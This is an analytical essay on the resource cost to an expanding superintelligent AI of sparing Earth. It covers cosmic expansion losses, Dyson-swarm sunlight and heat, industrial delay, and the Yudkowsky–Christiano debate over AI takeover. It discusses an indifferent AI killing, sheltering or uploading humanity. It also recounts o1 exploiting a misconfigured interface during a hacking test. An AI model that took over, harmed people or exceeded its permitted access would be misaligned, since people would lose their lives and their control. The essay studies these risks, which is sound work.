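A signal that leaves a year late misses a year of travel at today's scale, so R shrinks by one light-year. The affectable universe has volume V = (4/3)πR³, and losing a shell of thickness dR removes 4πR² dR. The fraction lost is

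dV/V = 3 dR/R,

or 3/R per year with R in light-years. For 16.5 billion light-years that is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. It amounts to about three galaxies a year on average, although whole clusters leave together.

The fraction lost by waiting hardly depends on the probes' speed. A probe that maintains f times light speed has a range of fR, which shrinks by f light-years a year, so f cancels out of the fraction lost. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2 per cent of light speed, below which the arrangement of nearby galaxies starts to matter. It is also roughly right for probes that coast and slow down, since exponential expansion shrinks every range in the same proportion.

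If the agent delays, it loses the galaxies it would have reached last. Travelling at nearly the speed of light, it would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. By waiting a year, it would lose galaxies at the very edge, which it would otherwise have reached after more than 100 billion years.

### Starlight burned in the meantime

Stars also burn fuel while the agent waits, but this matters little if the agent can get energy by dropping matter into black holes. Ord notes that this can release 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass as energy, whereas a star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into light over its whole life. The Sun radiates about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass each year, and the fraction of galaxies lost each year is about 2,700 times larger.

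An agent limited to fusion would lose more, but each year the Sun still fuses a share of its hydrogen only a thirteenth as large as the share of the universe lost to expansion.

Starlight matters most to an agent that can only collect the light as it shines. Such an agent loses stars by starting late, and it also has less time at each star it does reach. Suppose all stars go dark at the same time, R years from now, and ignore the expansion of space. At nearly light speed the agent can reach stars up to R light-years away, and a star at distance r will give it light for R − r years. The total is proportional to

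∫ r²(R − r) dr = R⁴/12, from r = 0 to r = R.

Doubling the reachable radius R gives the agent eight times as many stars and, on average, twice as long at each. The total starlight available to it therefore grows as the fourth power of R, so a year's delay loses 4/R of the starlight, compared with 3/R of the stars. Ord gives the 4/R figure for an agent that values the flow of starlight. With R at 16.5 billion light-years, the loss is one part in 4.1 billion.

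The right value of R depends on which stars the agent uses. If they all went dark in five billion years, when the Sun's core runs out of hydrogen, R would be five billion light-years and the agent would lose one part in 1.25 billion by waiting a year. The smallest red dwarfs will burn for trillions of years, so an agent that relied on them would lose little by arriving late, and the fraction lost per year of waiting would fall back toward 3/R.

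The table uses R = 16.5 billion light-years and Ord's unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable matter lost (3/R) | Share of reachable starlight lost (4/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.009 | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1.5 trillion |
| 1 month | 0.27 | 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 4.1 billion |
| 31 years | 99 | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 130 million |
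| 1,000 years | 3,200 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
| 1 million years | 3.2 million | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 4,100 |

If an AI launched nothing until it had dismantled Mercury, which takes 31 years in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, it would lose less than a hundred-millionth of the universe it could have reached.

The losses stay proportional to the delay for a very long time. Ord puts the loss of matter at 1 per cent after 50 million years, about 20 per cent after a billion and about 80 per cent after ten billion. He argues that waiting a year would therefore be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the probes, the chance of success or the use made of each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. For speed, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the volume within range grows as the cube of the speed.

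### If others are expanding too

The rate of 3/R assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies first. Suppose instead that expanding civilisations start at about the same time, an average distance D apart, and that each keeps whatever it reaches first. Neighbours spreading at a fraction f of light speed meet halfway, at D/2. If one of them starts a year late, the border moves f/2 light-years toward it. Its radius shrinks by a fraction f/D and its volume by

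3f/D.

Ord gave this formula as an off-the-cuff estimate, based on the physicist S. Jay Olson's model of expanding civilisations. With neighbours a billion light-years apart and probes close to light speed, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million, some 16 times the fraction lost without rivals. The loss would reach one part in a million only if neighbours were about three million light-years apart, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. At that range, the positions of individual galaxies would matter too much for the formula to be reliable.

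Nearby rivals raise the fraction lost but greatly reduce the number of galaxies the agent could reach first. If rivals confined it to a sphere with a radius of half a billion light-years, which holds about 470,000 galaxies, the agent would lose about 0.0014 of a galaxy by waiting a year, compared with three if it were alone. An agent that wanted as much matter as possible and did not know whether it had rivals would therefore lose the most, on average, if it had none. Ord thinks humanity is more likely than not to be alone in the affectable universe.

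Looking at the sky would not settle the question. By the time its first light reaches Earth, a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already come halfway here, and one expanding at 99 per cent of the speed of light has come 99 per cent of the way. Ord adds that a civilisation could stay hidden by delaying visible work in each galaxy until light from that work could no longer escape the territory the civilisation will eventually occupy.

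### Astronomical waste

The loss is very large in absolute terms. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing about human expansion, called unused starlight "astronomical waste" and estimated how many lives it could have supported. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the larger collection of galaxies around the Local Group, contains 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ people at once, so each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ potential lives. If people had to be biological, with ten billion living around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion potential lives a second.

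Bostrom counted the potential lives lost while the stars go unused, but not the galaxies that recede out of reach. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate, the delay could be even longer, since the universe's expansion takes 50 million years to remove 1 per cent of the affectable universe.

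A huge absolute loss from delay does not by itself mean that the agent should hurry, because a slightly better chance of success can be worth just as many lives. If waiting a century loses 10³⁸ lives out of a possible 10⁴⁶, raising the chance of success by one in a hundred million makes up for it. If the agent gains nothing by waiting, nothing offsets the loss, however small a fraction of the total it is.

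### Saving energy for a colder universe

An agent that mainly wants to compute might do best to gather matter early and use it late. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced aliens may be doing this, which would explain why we don't see them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot seasons.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information takes at least

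E = kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but they still have to erase errors. The coldest thing available to absorb heat is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at 2.7 K. As space expands it will cool, until after about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass-energy of Earth alone, saved until then, would pay for more computing than burning the whole observable universe today.

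Even so, the agent could not safely delay its launches, because a galaxy that has passed out of reach is lost whether the agent meant to use it now or in a trillion years. If the agent is willing to compute separately in each galaxy, the loss from delay is still 3/R.

An agent that needs all its results in one place would lose much less by waiting. Computers in distant galaxies would have to send their results within about 150 billion years, while the background radiation was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies computing until that deadline might add only as much as one galaxy could compute 500 billion years from now. Nearly all the value would then lie in the agent's own cluster, which gravity holds together, so the agent would lose almost nothing by waiting a year.

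Such an agent might still want to bring more matter home before the expansion of the universe carried it out of reach. Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival* (2024) describes a proposal by the physicist Dan Hooper to surround stars with collectors and use their light to push them inward. Moving stars at up to 10 per cent of light speed could increase the starlight available in the Local Group several thousandfold 30 billion years from now. The agent would therefore have a reason to start early, though a much smaller region would be at stake.

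The case for waiting to compute is doubtful. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the agent does not have to release its heat into the sky. It could power the erasures with an engine that runs on heat flowing from a hot body it controls to a cold one. This works equally well at any background temperature. Waiting would help only after the agent had taken control of all accessible matter and used up every temperature difference within it.

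This objection is strong, because Sandberg and colleagues themselves accept that ordered stores other than energy can be used up to erase information, and today's universe is full of them. If Bennett and colleagues are right, the cooling of the universe is another reason to take matter early. The agent could use even inert matter to build insulated containers, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and later exploit the temperature difference between that radiation and the colder sky. The two sides disagree about when to compute, but on both views the agent should secure its matter first.

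### If dark energy is weakening

The radius of 16.5 billion light-years depends on dark energy staying constant, which recent surveys have made less certain. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies to work out how fast space expanded at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) analyses DESI's first three years of data, and the results suggest that dark energy is weakening.

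Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model, w is always −1. DESI's data fit better if w was below −1 in the past and has since risen above it. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), the data differ from the standard model by 3.1 standard deviations when combined with measurements of the microwave background. Adding supernova data gives a difference of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue, or 3.2 to 3.3 after recalibration. A difference of 3.3 standard deviations would arise by chance about once in a thousand times.

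Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) uses all six years of data from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, and finds a difference of 2.2 standard deviations, or 2.3 with DESI's data added. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is very convinced by DESI's result, and cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident that its interpretation is wrong. DESI finished its planned five-year survey in April 2026, covering more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. In *The Largest 3D Map of the Universe Is Shaking Cosmology*, Lee (2026) expects the analysis to take months to years.

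A 2025 re-analysis by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion is not accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion.

The loss from delay depends on how w behaves over the next tens of billions of years. Ord describes three possibilities. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the agent can only ever reach a finite number of galaxies. If it settles between −1/3 and 0, there is no such limit. If it stays below −1, expansion eventually tears everything apart, down to atoms, and the agent has much less time.

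The Dark Energy Survey's best estimate for w today is −0.84. If w stayed there, R would be about 22 billion light-years and a year's delay would put one part in seven billion out of reach, slightly less than in the standard model. So a modest change in dark energy makes little difference. A large change would require w to keep rising, and surveys can't establish that it will because they observe only the past. The formula that cosmologists usually fit to the data doesn't settle the question either, because its best fit gives large positive values of w in the distant future, which *ΛCDM* (2025) calls surprising behaviour.

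In some models, the universe eventually collapses. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits one such model to the new data and finds a total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which about 19 billion remain. The agent would have a deadline, much like the one in the starlight calculation. Light could probably still cross a distance comparable to today's R before the end, so waiting a year would lose a few parts in ten billion, close to the standard figure.

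In other models the acceleration fades. Tasinato (2026), in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, proposes that dark energy will eventually thin out at the same rate as matter. In his fits to the data, the acceleration ends between about 27 and 92 billion years from now, and in the example history he plots, it ends after roughly 50 billion years. By then, light leaving Earth today would have crossed about 20 billion light-years, measured in present-day distances. That is beyond the standard model's limit, and in this model there would be no limit to how far the light could eventually reach. Tasinato describes this future as an extrapolation from an assumed law.

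If the limit disappeared, a year's delay would make the agent arrive a little later everywhere, but would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach. Ord doubts that the agent's resources would be unlimited, though, because most matter may decay before the agent reaches it. The agent would also eventually meet other civilisations, however rare they are, and their average distance would then determine how much the agent lost by waiting a year.

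## What sparing Earth costs in sunlight, matter and time

An expanding optimizer that spared Earth would have to let some sunlight through its swarm, leave Earth's rock unmined, and slow its early industry enough to keep the planet habitable. The lost sunlight and rock are fairly easy to calculate. The delay is harder to estimate, but it is by far the largest loss for an agent that can reach other galaxies.

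### A gap in the swarm

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so it intercepts a fraction R²/4d² of the Sun's light. This fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, and the intercepted light carries 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses the same fraction and compares it to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion.

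A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block this light unless the agent left a gap. *Welfare biology and AI*, a post about how advanced AI might affect animals and digital minds, compares two ways of doing so. In one, collectors with thrusters move aside as they pass between Earth and the Sun, so the gap follows Earth and takes up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm's area. In the other, the builders leave an empty band around the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit. The band takes up a fraction R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. The post also gives this fraction as one hundred-thousandth, which is too low by a factor of four.

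Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point, which makes the gaps much too small. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. For light from the Sun's whole face to reach all of Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 km across rather than 4,900 km. If the gap followed Earth, it would take up one part in 73,000 of the swarm. An empty band of that width would take up 0.74 per cent.

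Ordinary collectors also cannot stay out of the band, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Foil weighing less than a gram per square metre could hover outside the band on the pressure of sunlight, but the collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan are about 5,000 times too heavy for that.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a moving gap as possible but not easy, because collectors closer to the Sun travel faster than Earth and keep overtaking it. But the collectors would not need thrusters, because each could turn edge-on to the Sun while it crossed the gap, which would take seven hours at most. On average, each collector would have to do this only once every few decades.

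Most of the light leaving through the gap would miss Earth, but the agent could capture it with more collectors farther out. Alternatively, it could make the gap much smaller and use mirrors to direct nearly all the escaping light at Earth. To look like the Sun, the last set of mirrors would have to fill the same patch of sky. At 1.5 million km from Earth, they would be about 27,000 km across. Either method would require extra equipment but would bring the loss back down toward 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

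The agent would lose this light only when the swarm was nearly complete. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the swarm doubles about every eight months, so three years before completion it would block only 4 per cent of Earth's sunlight.

### Keeping the swarm's heat off Earth

Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the swarm's waste heat would also reach Earth. If a swarm at Mercury's distance turned all its sunlight into heat and radiated it evenly, Earth would receive an average of 340 watts of infrared per square metre. It would absorb nearly all of this, in addition to the 240 watts of sunlight it absorbs now. The total is nearly twice the level at which climate models predict a runaway greenhouse. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore right that the infrared would cook Earth unless the agent aimed it carefully.

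More efficient computers would not solve this. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that the outer temperature of a computing swarm depends only on the star's luminosity and the swarm's radius. The agent would have to send energy away in beams or probes to reduce the total heat.

*Welfare biology and AI* predicts that without a gap to let sunlight through, Earth's surface would freeze within months and its oceans over centuries. That would happen only if the agent kept its waste heat away from Earth. If a third of the captured energy left the solar system and the rest became evenly spread heat, Earth would absorb about 227 watts per square metre, almost as much as today. The planet would be dark but not necessarily frozen, though its surface might still be much colder than now because the air would absorb some of the infrared high above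 the ground.

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but trap heat around it. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates the temperatures for a swarm of solar cells, and a complete one would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters therefore suggests a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, or 4 per cent of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 K.

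pv magazine reports that this swarm would cover 22 per cent of the sphere, so an agent that protected Earth by building only that much would give up more than three-quarters of the power available from a complete one. It would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, equal to about 40 per cent of Mercury's mass. Sparing Earth would be very expensive with this design, but the agent could avoid the expense by building closer to the Sun and controlling where the heat went.

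A reflecting screen between Earth and the swarm, with a hole in the middle for sunlight, could control the heat. From Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would look like a disc about 46 degrees wide. A screen 1.5 million km from Earth would need a radius of about 630,000 km to cover it. At ten grams per square metre, the screen would weigh 1.3 × 10¹⁶ kg, or one part in 26 million of Mercury's mass. It would need active steering to stay in position, and it would have to reflect more than 99 per cent of the infrared to keep the extra heat below 2 watts per square metre, the ceiling Freitas proposed for industry on Earth. Nobody has designed such a screen, so this calculation shows only that it would need little material.

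### How large Earth looks depends on the comparison

Earth's share of the available matter ranges from a half to almost nothing, depending on what else the agent can reach.

| Matter the agent can use | Total mass (kg) | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rocky bodies of the inner solar system | 1.19 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 2 |
| All eight planets | 2.67 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 450 |
| Elements heavier than helium in the Sun | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 4,500 |
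| The whole Sun | 1.99 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 330,000 |
| Ordinary matter in the affectable universe, excluding thin gas between galaxies | about 6 × 10⁵⁰ | 1 in 10²⁶ |

The last row uses Ord's estimate that the affectable universe contains about 10⁵³ kg of mass and energy. Dark energy makes up 69 per cent of that. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of the rest, and it is unclear whether anyone could use them. Counting all of it would reduce Earth's share to about one part in 2 × 10²⁸.

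For an agent that needed rock within a few decades, Earth would be half the supply, since the Sun and other galaxies could not serve as substitutes in that time. But the agent could get little of Earth's rock that quickly, because waste heat would stretch the dismantling over tens of thousands of years. It could also build a thin swarm from about a thousandth of Mercury. In the long run, Earth's share of the Sun and of the affectable universe is a better measure of what the agent would give up by sparing it.

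Ord puts the power of all the starlight in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight that falls on Earth is about 4.3 × 10⁻³⁰ of that.

These losses are tiny compared with the loss from even a short delay. Each year of delay loses one part in 5.5 billion, so leaving Earth's matter alone forever would lose as much as starting about two nanoseconds late, and leaving a simple moving gap in the swarm would lose as much as starting about 23 nanoseconds late. If the agent plans to collect resources from other galaxies, the main loss from sparing Earth is therefore time.

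### Two guesses about the delay

The two best-known estimates of the delay are guesses. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views, which he found implausible, would suggest a delay of hours or days. He put the resources an AI could gain by killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

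In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He put the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Neither he nor Christiano shows a calculation.

Their guesses about time and resources are consistent with each other. A month's delay loses one part in 66 billion of the reachable matter. Losing a billionth would take a delay of five and a half years, and losing a trillionth would take two days.

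A reader of Redwood Research's notes objected that even a billionth of the reachable galaxies is at least one whole galaxy. By Ord's count, it is about 20 galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about humanity's future under AI control, uses Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 4 billion reachable galaxies, which would make it four. Greenblatt agreed that the absolute amount is very large. At the standard rate, though, a one-month delay loses only about a quarter of a galaxy.

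Christiano also argued that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a much greater danger to people than the Dyson swarm. The calculations above support him on what an agent would lose, since slowing that growth would set it back far more than leaving a gap in the swarm.

Another suggested gain from killing everything is the energy stored in living things. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. If that held over the whole planet, the biosphere would supply about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, enough to run industry at Freitas's ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts for almost five years. That could be useful early on, but a complete swarm would collect as much in less than a thousandth of a second.

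### Counting the forgone doublings

To test the guesses about delay roughly, suppose an agent that spares Earth stops expanding industry there at Freitas's ceiling, a little under six doublings from today's power use. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that a slightly higher level, 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, would warm Earth by 0.7 K. That estimate leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably raise the warming to between 2 and 3 K, so the lower ceiling is safer.

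An indifferent agent could continue until the heat threatened its machines. If the machines could work on ground at 1,000 K, Earth's surface could radiate about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is 15 doublings above the ceiling. Heat would limit the agent before fuel did. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, according to *Welfare biology and AI*, enough for more than 17,000 years at that power. An agent that stopped near the runaway greenhouse threshold would get only about five doublings above the ceiling.

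Giving up 15 doublings on Earth does not mean giving up 15 doublings altogether, because industry can keep growing in space. Suppose the indifferent agent doubles its industry n more times on Earth and then launches a seed. The sparing agent launches at the ceiling instead, so its seed is 2ⁿ times lighter and needs n doublings in space to catch up. The delay is therefore

delay = n × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

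If industry grew as fast in space as on Earth, sparing Earth would cause no delay. If each doubling took twice as long in space, the delay would equal the doubling time on Earth multiplied by the number of doublings that would otherwise have happened there. The table uses the second assumption and the standard rate of loss.

| Doubling time on Earth | Delay for 5 forgone doublings | Share of reachable matter lost | Delay for 15 forgone doublings | Share of reachable matter lost |
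|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 1 in 57 billion | 15 weeks | 1 in 19 billion |
| 1 month | 5 months | 1 in 13 billion | 15 months | 1 in 4.4 billion |
| 1 year | 5 years | 1 in 1.1 billion | 15 years | 1 in 370 million |

Forethought estimates that robot-built industry would take roughly a year to double for the first time. The fastest doubling time Binder calculated for building a solar grid with today's factories is close to a month. Doubling in a week would probably require nanotechnology.

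Greenblatt's guess that the delay would be less than a month is optimistic for an industry that doubles monthly. With 15 forgone doublings, it holds only if industry in space takes no more than 7 per cent longer to double than industry on Earth. His looser limit of a year allows up to 80 per cent longer. The delay would be hours or days if industry doubled every few hours, but Binder's work on energy suggests that this is too fast for any industry that needs a power grid.

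The delay could also be much longer than either guess. If industry on Earth doubled every month while lunar factories took two years to double, as in NASA's design, making up 15 doublings would take about 29 years. The agent would lose one part in 190 million, more than Greenblatt's billionth. In that case it would do better to keep building equipment on Earth and launching it.

The agent could launch a great deal without exceeding the heat ceiling. A tenth of 10¹⁵ watts is enough power to lift 1.6 million kg off Earth each second, ignoring launch losses. If the cargo were plastic solar film like Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, a month of launches would provide about 11 times as much power in space as the ceiling allows on the ground. Making the film would take less energy than launching it. This suggests that the ceiling need not delay the growth of power for long, but the agent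 would need an entirely new kind of launcher, because carrying that much by Starship would take sixteen launches every second.

A fast-growing agent could also briefly exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to industry that runs for years and the oceans take time to warm. An industry that doubled weekly could reach 10¹⁷ watts, a hundred times the ceiling, after releasing only enough heat to warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by about 0.9 K. If it then moved off Earth or shut down almost at once, it would give up about eight doublings instead of 15. An industry that doubled yearly would gain only about one extra doubling this way. In either case, the ocean's slow warming would do little to protect people near the factories, because land and air warm much faster.

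The calculation suggests that sparing Earth would delay the AI by weeks to about a year, if industry takes between a week and a month to double and can grow nearly as fast in space as on Earth. The heat limits and the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach come from physics, but the doubling times and the speed of growth in space are guesses.

An impatient agent could lose far more from that delay. If it valued resources 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value to it by about 0.08 per cent, which is about 55 million times the share of galaxies lost. Redwood Research's notes make an exception for such agents. They also make one for AIs that cannot coordinate in an industrial race, because even a month's pause could put one AI far behind its rivals.

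### Four ways to spare people

An agent could keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. Greenblatt ranks the options he considers by how much the agent would have to give up. Preserving Earth ranks highest, followed by keeping people physically alive, and then by keeping them only as uploads, which are scanned minds running on computers. The agent could also move people off Earth, but Greenblatt gives no separate estimate for this.

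| What the agent does | Greenblatt's guess at the share of resources lost | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the biosphere intact | Probably under a billionth | 1 in 19 billion to 1 in 4.4 billion, from 15 forgone doublings at a week or a month each |
| Keeps people in shelters on Earth | Less than for the biosphere | About 1 in 110 billion to build the shelters |
| Moves people off Earth | None given | About 1 in 3 trillion for launch energy, plus the cost of habitats |
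| Scans people into computers | About a trillionth, possibly less | Not possible without knowing how long scanning takes |

To leave the biosphere intact, the agent has to accept every constraint described so far. It has to limit heat on the ground, let sunlight through its swarm, keep the swarm's infrared away from Earth and leave Earth's rock in place.

If people lived in shelters, the agent could boil the oceans and destroy the rest of the biosphere. Yudkowsky points out that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps would take roughly 80 terawatts, because crops turn only about 1 per cent of the power into food. That is four times humanity's present energy use, but only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Shelters on hot ground would also need powerful cooling.

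The main burden would be building the shelters in time. If each person needed ten tonnes of structure and each kilogram took 20 megajoules to make, the job would take all the power of industry running at the heat ceiling for about 19 days. The mass per person is an assumption, and at a hundred tonnes each the job would take six months. But the agent could then use Earth's surface at full power, so it would keep most of the 15 doublings it would otherwise forgo.

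Moving people off Earth would give the agent the planet's matter as well. Launching eight billion people at 100 kg each, including some equipment, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules, which industry at the ceiling would use in 14 hours. This again ignores launch losses. Their habitats would be much heavier, perhaps 1,000 tonnes per person if most of the mass were rock for radiation shielding, but would still total only about a billionth of Earth's mass. Industry in space could build them easily once it was large, but until then people would have to stay on a habitable Earth or in shelters, so moving them would mainly save matter rather than time.

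Uploading people might save both. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that a complete swarm could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second per human brain, running eight billion minds would take about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ of that capacity and draw about 300 gigawatts, not much less than their bodies use. Doing without farms, air and cooling would save more, as would storing the scans until computers were plentiful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes a suggestion that an AI might digitise everyone early and rebuild them physically later.

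Greenblatt's trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days. Nobody knows whether an agent could scan everyone that quickly, because no human brain has yet been scanned in enough detail to run on a computer. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would not accept it on reflection, so an agent that scanned everyone without asking might, by his count, spare far fewer people than it scanned.

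Restarting humanity later would take even fewer resources, but it would save no one now alive. In a reply under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essay's author suggests that a stingy superintelligence could do this from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs at first playing the part of human society.

Living people could also build a rival superintelligence, so the agent might want to guard them. Soares argued that killing them would be easier than monitoring them. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's metabolism. If each person's guards used 1,000 watts, ten times what a human body uses, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. An agent with a swarm could easily supply that, but it is nearly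 half of humanity's present power use, so an agent that had only just taken over might struggle to supply it.

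## Whether an AI would pay so small a price

Sparing Earth would probably delay an AI by a few weeks to a year, causing it to lose less than a billionth of the matter it could otherwise reach. People in the dispute agree that this fraction is small, but disagree about whether an AI would have any reason to give it up.

### An indifferent agent takes both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that places no value on people or other sentient life. The Sun would supply far more energy than the biosphere, but the AI could use both. It would leave the biosphere alone only if collecting its energy took more energy than it yielded. Any surplus would let the AI think, design or launch probes slightly sooner, and so reach more galaxies.

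An AI with few machines would first use them where it gained the most, which might not be in a forest. It would still harvest the forest later, and waste heat from its factories could kill the forest before then.

People often object that humans have not killed all the cows, but Soares answers that humans cannot yet turn a cow's matter into anything they want more. Horse numbers fell sharply once people had cars, and the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange matter freely could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the atoms.

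### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion in reply to people who say the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate, could easily give a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a pile of forty-one stones, which almost nobody keeps at home even though it would be easy.

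Critics pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless species from extinction. One suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault seizes a company that earned its founder $77 a year, makes a fortune from it, and hears the founder ask for the $77 back to live on. A human might well agree to that, but he would do so because he cared about fairness or about the founder. The critics have shown that Yudkowsky's example is weak, but his argument still holds, because it is that the decision depends almost entirely on whether someone cares and very little on how rich he is.

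People might instead try to buy the sunlight by trading with the AI. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and works alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

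Ricardo's result assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that the more productive country gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. Yudkowsky compares selling goods to a superintelligence with trying to get $77 from Arnault for an Oreo cookie, which he can buy more cheaply elsewhere. A rough calculation supports the comparison. If a full swarm performs 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁷, the sunlight that falls on Earth could run about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ minds, more than half a million for each living person. The AI would gain from leaving people that light only if they produced more than all those minds could.

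The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence trying to capture all of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky first gives a commercial reason to expect this. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model used a misconfigured control interface to start a new copy of the server and had that copy print the answer.

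The episode is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, because o1 was working on a task its testers had set. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an AI with a hundred goals will keep wanting more energy if a little more can always advance even one of them.

### How little concern would be enough

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. In his reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano objects that Soares passes over the real question of whether an AI would have such a reason. If killing people gains an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh that gain.

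A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Humans are the only highly intelligent agents anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. AI systems learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for appearing kind, so he sees no reason to be confident that they will be a million times less kind than humans. But people devote far more to raising and eating animals than to protecting them, so a little kindness does not guarantee good treatment.

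Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, agreed with Christiano almost entirely. He added that an AI might keep people alive for trade or science, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

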